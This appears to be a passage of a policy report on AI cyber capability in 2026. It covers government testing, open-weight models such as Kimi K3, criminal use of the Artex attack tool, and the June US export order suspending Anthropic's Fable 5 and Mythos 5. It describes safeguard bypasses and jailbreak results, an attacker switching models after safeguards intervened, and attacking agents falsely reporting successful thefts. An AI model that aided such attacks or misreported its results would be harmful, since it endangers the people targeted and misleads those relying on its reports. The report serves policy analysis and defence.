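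Governments can also test released models without asking the developers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did so in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four models helped plan a physical attack that outside experts judged workable, although each showed some resistance. Each model was tested only once, so the results cannot be used to rank the four or estimate how often their safeguards fail. The exercise covered the products that customers use, whereas developers choose which version to give CAISI, but it came too late to warn anyone before release.

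Funding limits what any American tester can do. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. OpenAI's bug hunt with GPT-6 Cyber reportedly cost $1.2 million, equal to 12% of CAISSI's annual budget. The centre has also lost staff and leaders. Its director left in April, days after he was appointed, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in. OpenAI has urged the government to give the centre more money and responsibility, even though OpenAI would be among the companies it tests.

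The argument over who should control the testing sharpened in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, adds that treating model safety as a national-security matter pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Defenders of the change think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding.

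Security agencies have the strongest claim to run some of the tests, because they know the adversaries and the secret networks. Their involvement does not have to end publication, since the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and publishes regularly. But the American record gives the critics some grounds for concern. The director who left in April had worked at Anthropic, and Hindustan Times reported that some officials believed the White House forced him out because of its feud with the company. If staff changes can follow a quarrel with one developer, readers would want to see the evidence behind an unfavourable report on that developer's model or a favourable report on a rival's.

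Logan Koepke, of the civil rights organisation Upturn, asks what role remains for government testers if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside auditors. An auditor can check whether OpenAI's monitoring works as promised, but it would not normally have a replica of a military network on which to test Astra, or an intelligence service's list of the people most likely to steal the model.

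## Open-weight models and the spread of cyber capability

Auditors, government testers and vetting programmes depend on a developer controlling who uses its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it releases the model, because anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

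### What a developer gives up

A downloaded open-weight model lacks the developer's classifiers and account checks, as a stolen copy of a closed model would, and whoever holds it can often train away its refusals. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

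Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that its model writes exploits for a records system that hundreds of hospitals use. If the model is closed, the developer can block requests for those exploits the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal will keep the old one.

The size of some open-weight models makes them hard for criminals to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many criminals would therefore have to rent servers or buy access from a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor its customers and ban them, but a banned customer can go to another host.

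### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which includes 41 flaws in the V8 browser component, and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test on a company network. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

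| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws on which the model ran code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two strongest |

Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

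The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for 1 success in 10 attempts and 35% to 93% for 7 in 10. The intervals overlap, but two equally good models would differ by this much only about 2% of the time. On ExploitBench, 0 successes on 41 flaws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on similar flaws, far below the closed models' 49%.

Kimi K3 earned its 32.2% through partial progress, without finishing any exploits, but it can still be dangerous. GPT-5.5 also finished no exploits in Lee and Brumley's standard runs, yet it sometimes took over The Last Ones. Kimi K3 succeeded there once, and the institutes concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

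The institutes disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests. A criminal without trusted access might therefore get more help with an exploit from Kimi K3 than from a much stronger closed model.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, so its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores cover other skills too. Kimi K3's score has a wider interval than the others'. On the overall scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

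A user who runs the model privately also has to control its behavior without the developer's help. Woodward and Rogoyski quote Moonshot's warning in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions in ambiguous situations.

### How far open models trail

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, five months after Opus 4.5 came out. AISI concluded from these comparisons that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

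That range understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of cyber capability, so its lag there must be longer than seven months. AISI treats results from cyber ranges as weaker evidence than results from narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

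AISI's time-horizon estimate from February gives a way to convert months into ability. If the length of task that a frontier model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of *L* months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(L / 4.7)

If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those an open model can handle. When an open model can handle tasks that take an expert one hour, the best closed model can handle tasks of roughly two to three hours. At the same rate of growth, the lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 would have meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long.

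The calculation assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped above the trend in April. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The later Kimi K3 assessment does not give a lag in months. However, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April, so Kimi K3 was more than three months behind on that measure.

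Progress among open models has also been uneven. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1's cyber capability. Kimi K3 followed eight months later and got six steps further than GLM-5.2, which had come out only the month before.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027. With the longer lag seen in 2025, it would do so between March and July. Astra was another large advance, so open-weight models could take longer to catch up than either forecast suggests.

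A four-month lag between closed and open-weight models leaves little time for repairs. Suppose a defender uses a closed model to find a flaw on the day the model is released, and reports the flaw immediately. If the software's owner takes the customary 90 days to publish a patch, customers have about a month to install it before attackers can download a model able to find the same flaw. If the owner publishes the patch in two weeks, customers have more than three months.

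### Cheaper and mid-tier models

Attackers don't always need the best model, because they can run a cheap one many times. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4-Pro.

Suppose an expensive model succeeds in 60% of runs and a cheap one in 3%. Then 71 independent attempts with the cheap model have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97⁷¹). But if the cheap model always gets stuck at the same step, extra runs don't help. V4-Pro's poor results on The Last Ones suggest that its low price alone wouldn't make up for its weaknesses in a long attack.

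XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, thinks mid-tier models crossed a threshold in 2026. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports XBOW's finding that many mid-tier models could now complete moderately complex agentic tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier. Its examples included GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with more time the cheaper models can "leapfrog the big frontier model". XBOW has a commercial interest in making AI attacks seem urgent, but AISI's price figures support the economic part of its argument.

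XBOW's results also show how quickly cyber capability spreads beyond the most advanced models. GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because attackers often can't see the source code. By August, XBOW considered GPT-5.5 only near the frontier.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open and six closed models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, using versions available by the end of January 2026. The models quickly solved capture-the-flag tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They rarely recovered from errors, so they tended to succeed on the first try or not at all. The laboratory also expanded its test of autonomous attacks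 to 32 environments.

A model that can't recover from errors should almost never finish a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 succeeded once in July, which suggests that the limit the Shanghai researchers found had begun to weaken, although the two tests used different tasks.

### Which models attackers use

The best evidence about attackers' choices comes from Artex, an open-source penetration-testing tool that appeared in July 2026. Artex has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one and gives it a goal. The model's agents then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Artex's developer closed the project in October, after reports of criminal use, but copies still circulate.

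Researchers at the security company Check Point found ten Artex installations that had exposed their full records by mistake. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese models dominated, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, and that three of the ten had American models set up. After Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards intervened, one operator switched to weaker Chinese models and continued the attack.

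The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) likewise describes Chinese models as the most common, and attributes this to their ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. The alert draws on published research, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Ten installations is a small sample, and it includes only operators careless enough to expose their records. Some were attacking Chinese gaming services and may therefore have been more likely than other criminals to choose Chinese models.

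These records also don't establish that attackers downloaded the weights, because DeepSeek sells access through its own servers too, where it could monitor and ban users. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC blames "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If resellers supply much of the criminal market, keeping weights private would block only one of the attackers' sources.

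The table shows three of the campaigns that Check Point reconstructed. Most of the figures are from *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a Polish-language report by Spider's Web.

| Target | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 services, about 36 billion tokens, $700 to $1,500 | More than 300 certificates, of which 3 were usable |
| Accounts for a mobile game | 13 sites, about 5 days | More than 190,000 sets of login data, of which perhaps 6,000 still worked |
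| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives, 4 days | 230 reported security findings and no money |

At the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6, 36 billion tokens would have cost about $31,000, though a stronger model might have needed fewer tokens. Hardly anyone would pay $31,000 for three certificates, but cheap models make even inefficient attacks affordable.

The cryptocurrency agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, recorded an attacker's DeepSeek agent searching 84 systems, finding one that looked vulnerable and failing to break into it. These failures resemble the false successes that Claude reported to the GTG-1002 spies in 2025.

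### The attacks of late 2026

The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise lack. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Counts of Artex installations are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Some installations belong to legitimate testers, and others are hidden from scans behind firewalls. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives 1,608 live, publicly accessible installations. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 hosts, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identical hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Only 155 of the 1,465 hosts also ran another tool that Censys classed as a threat.

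The evidence about particular attacks varies in strength:

| Victim | What officials or the victim have stated | What is attributed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Attackers using Artex took personal information on about 67,000 people | The security company CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money |
| Customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software | A compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments further down the supply chain | Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state |
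| European Commission | An incident compromised the Commission | Press reports name Artex as the tool |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | A cyberattack disrupted online services | The prime minister sees signs of AI tools |

The first two rows rely on the FBI's account and on the companies' attributions. In the South Korean case, the attackers mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, but also used two closed American products, Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026).

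The DWP, which pays benefits and pensions in Britain, announced disruption to some online services on 27 November and later confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", as Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reported. Burnham ordered an urgent review of government cyber defences.

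Burnham's statement is an inference from how the attack looked. Conventional software can also attack quickly, so the speed suggests AI was used but does not prove it. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the government has not named the attackers, the AI tools or the methods. The DWP said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, but investigators were still checking whether anyone had accessed or removed information. Payments continued as normal. Engadget described the incident as "an AI-powered hack", which goes further than the government's evidence. Nothing published connects the attack to Artex or to an open-weight model.

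Ordinary defences should still work well against the attacks that investigators have documented, because those attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes limiting how many requests an account can make and planting decoys. A decoy gives early warning and wastes the attacking agent's time and budget, which reduces the advantage of using a cheap model.

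### The argument over open release

Defenders have good reasons to want open models. A hospital can search its own code for flaws without sending it to another company, and a small security firm can adapt a model to its work and pay only for computing. If Anthropic or OpenAI turns a software maintainer away, the maintainer can still use an open model. Some safety research, including some at AISI, also requires access to model weights.

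Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that a country that relies on American closed models for its defence can lose them within days, as happened when Anthropic suspended two models in June. No government can remotely disable a copy of an open model that a country already holds. They recommend open models as one hedge, alongside guaranteed access to closed models, shared regional capacity and better basic security. They caution that the open-weight hedge is more exposed to politics than people commonly assume.

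Open models can also help fix vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai set an attacking AI against a defending one in repeated rounds and found that this improved the fix rate. A defender can leave such a system running for weeks if the model is cheap enough.

The case against release is strongest for models that can break into well-protected networks. Organisations would have to defend against such a model for as long as they ran software it could attack, and old hospital equipment may stay in use for many years after a model becomes available.

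How much harm withholding weights would prevent depends on what attackers can already get. Criminals already do well enough with cheap models and default passwords, so withholding a slightly better open model would hardly affect them. An open model as capable as Astra would be different, because it would give the public an ability that only a few tightly controlled systems now have. But if another company was about to publish an equally capable model, withholding the weights would gain defenders only a few weeks.

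Models well below the frontier also provide the benefits of openness. A clinic looking for exposed services and default passwords doesn't need a model that can take over a hardened network. Publishing weights is therefore easier to justify for a model like GLM-5.2 than for one that could solve Zero Energy, at least until defenders have had time to use equivalent closed models.

Before each release, developers could test the version an attacker would have, with its refusals trained away. They could then offer the model through their own servers while holding back the weights. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after making the model available this way, and the institutes published their assessment four days before the planned weight release. A gap of several months would give defenders time to act on the results.

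## Government restrictions on who may use a model

A government can order a developer to cut off users of a closed model because the model stays on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. In June 2026, the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

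### Eighteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the order, then disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
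| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

These dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19. Some other accounts are off by one day. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* implies that the order came on 13 June, and Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) dates Fable 5's return to 30 June.

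Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond.

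On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Anthropic's foreign staff got the same exemption. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone until the government lifted the order.

### The reported reasons

Lutnick wrote in a letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Homeland Security Newswire gives two reported reasons: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and the safeguards on public models could be bypassed in limited cases.

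Neither reason alone explains why the order covered both models. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had it with fewer safeguards. Unauthorised access to a restricted model was a reason to tighten vetting, but not to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The two reasons together could explain the order, but Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it.

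More is known about the bypass than about the unauthorised access. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later gave the same exploit task to eight other models. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had gained no control using any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

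Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the demonstration was easy, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because an attacker might have used it to get help with something harder. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, so they could have checked Anthropic's claim by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the bypass.

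### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and accepted that it would flag harmless coding requests more often. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards too, it supports Anthropic's claim that the order was disproportionate.

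Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its own staff.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will provide computing and dedicated teams for joint security research.
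- It will help to write a voluntary standard for testing and securing frontier models.

Lutnick described the agreement more vaguely, as a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether officials gained any say over when Anthropic launches a model. In the 26 June letter, he reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

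It is also unclear what persuaded the government to lift the order, because the new classifier, the commitments and commercial pressure all came in the same two and a half weeks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the role of an alleged link to China also remains unclear.

### Export control on a chip, a file and a service

Export controls are easiest to apply to physical goods. A company that wants to sell an advanced chip abroad applies for a licence, and customs officers can inspect the shipment.

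Under American rules, sending a model's weights to a server in Paris would be an export. Giving them to a French engineer in San Francisco could also count as one, because the rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

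Offering a model as a service is different because the weights don't move. Someone in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this advice was still on the department's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

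Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The department had often sent such notices, called "is informed" letters, to stop chip sales to China. This time it required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

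The order left Americans free to use the models, so a Russian intelligence officer could still use an American account. The wide scope has some logic, though, since he could otherwise use a Canadian account as well.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the government might defend its reading of the law by pointing to distillation. A foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, so access to the service arguably gives away some of the technology. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work back from it towards the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why possible distillation should make access to a model one.

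Another argument is that the regulations cover the model's answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working exploit written by Fable 5 might qualify. This argument addresses the danger more directly, but it would only justify stopping Fable 5 from giving exploits to foreign users. Translating a recipe for them would remain legal. Justifying a ban on all foreign use would require showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not block exploits while allowing harmless answers, which was the fact in dispute.

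A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the order a week later, which made most of the customer's requests to the court moot.

### Why nationality is hard to check

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. For example, a French student in Boston has an American IP address, but the regulations count her as a foreign national unless she is a lawful permanent resident.

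Many people also use a model through another company's product. Suppose the firm that sells the library program uses Fable 5 to answer readers' questions about the catalogue. Anthropic sees requests from one American company. To comply with the order, the firm would have to check each reader's passport before answering. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

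Even an accurate check would allow many violations. If a service had 10 million foreign users and its check stopped 99% of them, it would still serve 100,000 people illegally. A company that faced criminal penalties and had an hour and a half to decide therefore had good reason to switch the models off.

A nationality check would also work best on the people who pose the least danger. An intelligence officer can obtain a stolen American identity or pay an American to open an account, whereas the student in Boston would probably tell the truth. Nationality is easier to control in a programme that already vets its users. The exemption of 26 June took this approach by naming organisations whose staff could use Mythos 5.

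### What the order meant for allies

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the suspension as a warning to every country that depends on foreign models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and no other country has a model in the top fifty. Businesses in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without notice, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Those that had bought access through a big cloud company lost it too, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of who resold its model.

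This suspension hurt defenders more than attackers, whereas an ordinary supplier failure affects both alike. Attackers could still use open-weight models, stolen accounts or other closed models, while a hospital that obeyed the law could not use the newest Anthropic models. In an open letter quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*, security experts similarly complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

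The order weakened cyber defence only to a limited extent, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable 5 already sent cyber requests to one of them. Most of the loss came from Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations had. The loss lasted longer for allies because the exemption of 26 June covered American organisations. When the government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with it to widen access for foreign partners.

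The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the motive, since American users lost the models too, but a hospital that relies on a model needs a fallback whether or not the US government meant to cut it off.

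Chinese organisations already had no access to Mythos before the June order. In April a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access at a conference in Singapore, and the company refused. The New York Times reported that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly directed the request, while the Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with it and denied any government connection. Anthropic itself chose to exclude Chinese organisations, whereas the US government's June order excluded allied defenders as well.

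### Building, buying or negotiating

Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unrealistic for almost any country to avoid this dependence by building its own frontier model. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a country that matched the leaders once and then kept its budget constant would, two years later, have about 8% of the money it needed. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for the British supercomputer Isambard-AI. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, but it would have to import the processors, which are also subject to American export controls.

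A cheaper option is to run an existing open-weight or licensed model on domestic computers, which costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because access to a download site can end as suddenly as access to a service. Governments also need suitable hardware. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Such a model could sort alerts and rank patches by urgency, but Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, so it could not replace Mythos 5 for finding difficult flaws.

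Buying from several suppliers helps only if no single government can restrict them all. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the US government's request led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. A British bank that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would have kept access to older OpenAI models but might not have got the new one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend buying models produced in different countries and keeping an open-weight fallback that staff test regularly.

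An ally could negotiate for what the other options leave out, such as published criteria for restrictions, consultation before a suspension, and exemptions for its security agencies and infrastructure. It might have to give something in return, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for closer access to American AI.

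Satellite navigation shows the limits of such promises. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Few countries could build their own frontier AI, so an agreement with a tested fallback is more practical. The agreement might have kept Mythos 5 running in allied security agencies in June, and the fallback would limit the damage if Washington broke the agreement.

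### Restrictions since June

The government requested, rather than ordered, the limits on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI called them a "short-term step". OpenAI itself later decided to limit GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

In July there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. An association objected on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published. That week they had been making the opposite case to policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A ban would weaken the main fallback for countries that fear losing access to American models, at least where their companies depend on American hosting.

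As of early December 2026, the June order appeared to be the only one of its kind. But "is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it.

### Whether restricting one model is enough

Riegler and colleagues argue that limiting access to one model is necessary but not enough, because the danger comes from the whole system the model is part of. Amazon's researchers had shown what Fable 5 did when prompted in a particular way on a particular task. To judge the danger, officials needed to know what this combination of model, prompting and task could do that other public models could not.

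The paper's experiment with a very small model showed how much a scaffold can contribute, and the paper cites a larger example called AgentFlow. When researchers changed only the scaffold, the success rate on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%. AgentFlow's automated search for better scaffolds also helped an open-weight model find ten zero-days in a widely used browser. The search used 192 AI chips for seven days, which would cost about $48,000 at $1.50 per chip-hour. A ban on Fable 5 would not stop a group with that much money and the necessary expertise from doing the same.

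Riegler and colleagues also show why a count of successful jailbreaks is a poor basis for a ban. They sent 225 automated attacks to each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge rated 61% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read the answers the judge had counted as successes and found usable harmful content in 46% of all attacks on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. A regulator who banned every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have banned both. The zero for Claude depends on one reader's judgement, but three automated graders using a published standard also found a large gap between the models.

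Riegler and colleagues propose that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it. European law doesn't clearly cover people who build scaffolds around models. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses no training compute. Riegler and colleagues admit that criminals would ignore a duty to assess. The duty is meant to give governments and buyers reliable measurements, so it would complement restrictions on models rather than replace them.

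The strongest argument for a restriction like the June order is that even a short delay gives defenders time. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions give defenders time against particular exploits, but they think the effect on overall cyber capability is smaller, because GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. The order also did not slow other developers, so it delayed only the attackers who would have used these two models.

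What defenders can do during the delay matters as much as its length. If the library firm uses a restricted model to find and fix 10 flaws a month, an 18-day head start lets it fix about six before attackers get the same model. But defenders also lost Mythos 5 for the first 14 days of the June suspension. Some American organisations had Mythos 5 while Fable 5 was unavailable only in the last few days, when the firm could have fixed one or two flaws.

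A pause can also be worthwhile while officials find out how serious a bypass is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the bypass exposes all of a model's hacking skill, and that this would cause $5 billion of damage before anyone fixed the bypass. The expected loss is $100 million, so a pause that prevents it and costs less is justified, even if the bypass later proves trivial. This argument could have supported suspending Fable 5 for a few days. It is a much weaker argument for withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, or for continuing the suspension after tests had shown what the bypass could do.

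Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that the administration's AI policy showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Rasser wants a standard process for evaluating security risks. He also wants remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown. In June, for example, the government could have given Anthropic a week to block the bypass, required closer monitoring of cyber requests in the meantime, and left Mythos 5 available to the defenders it had already vetted.
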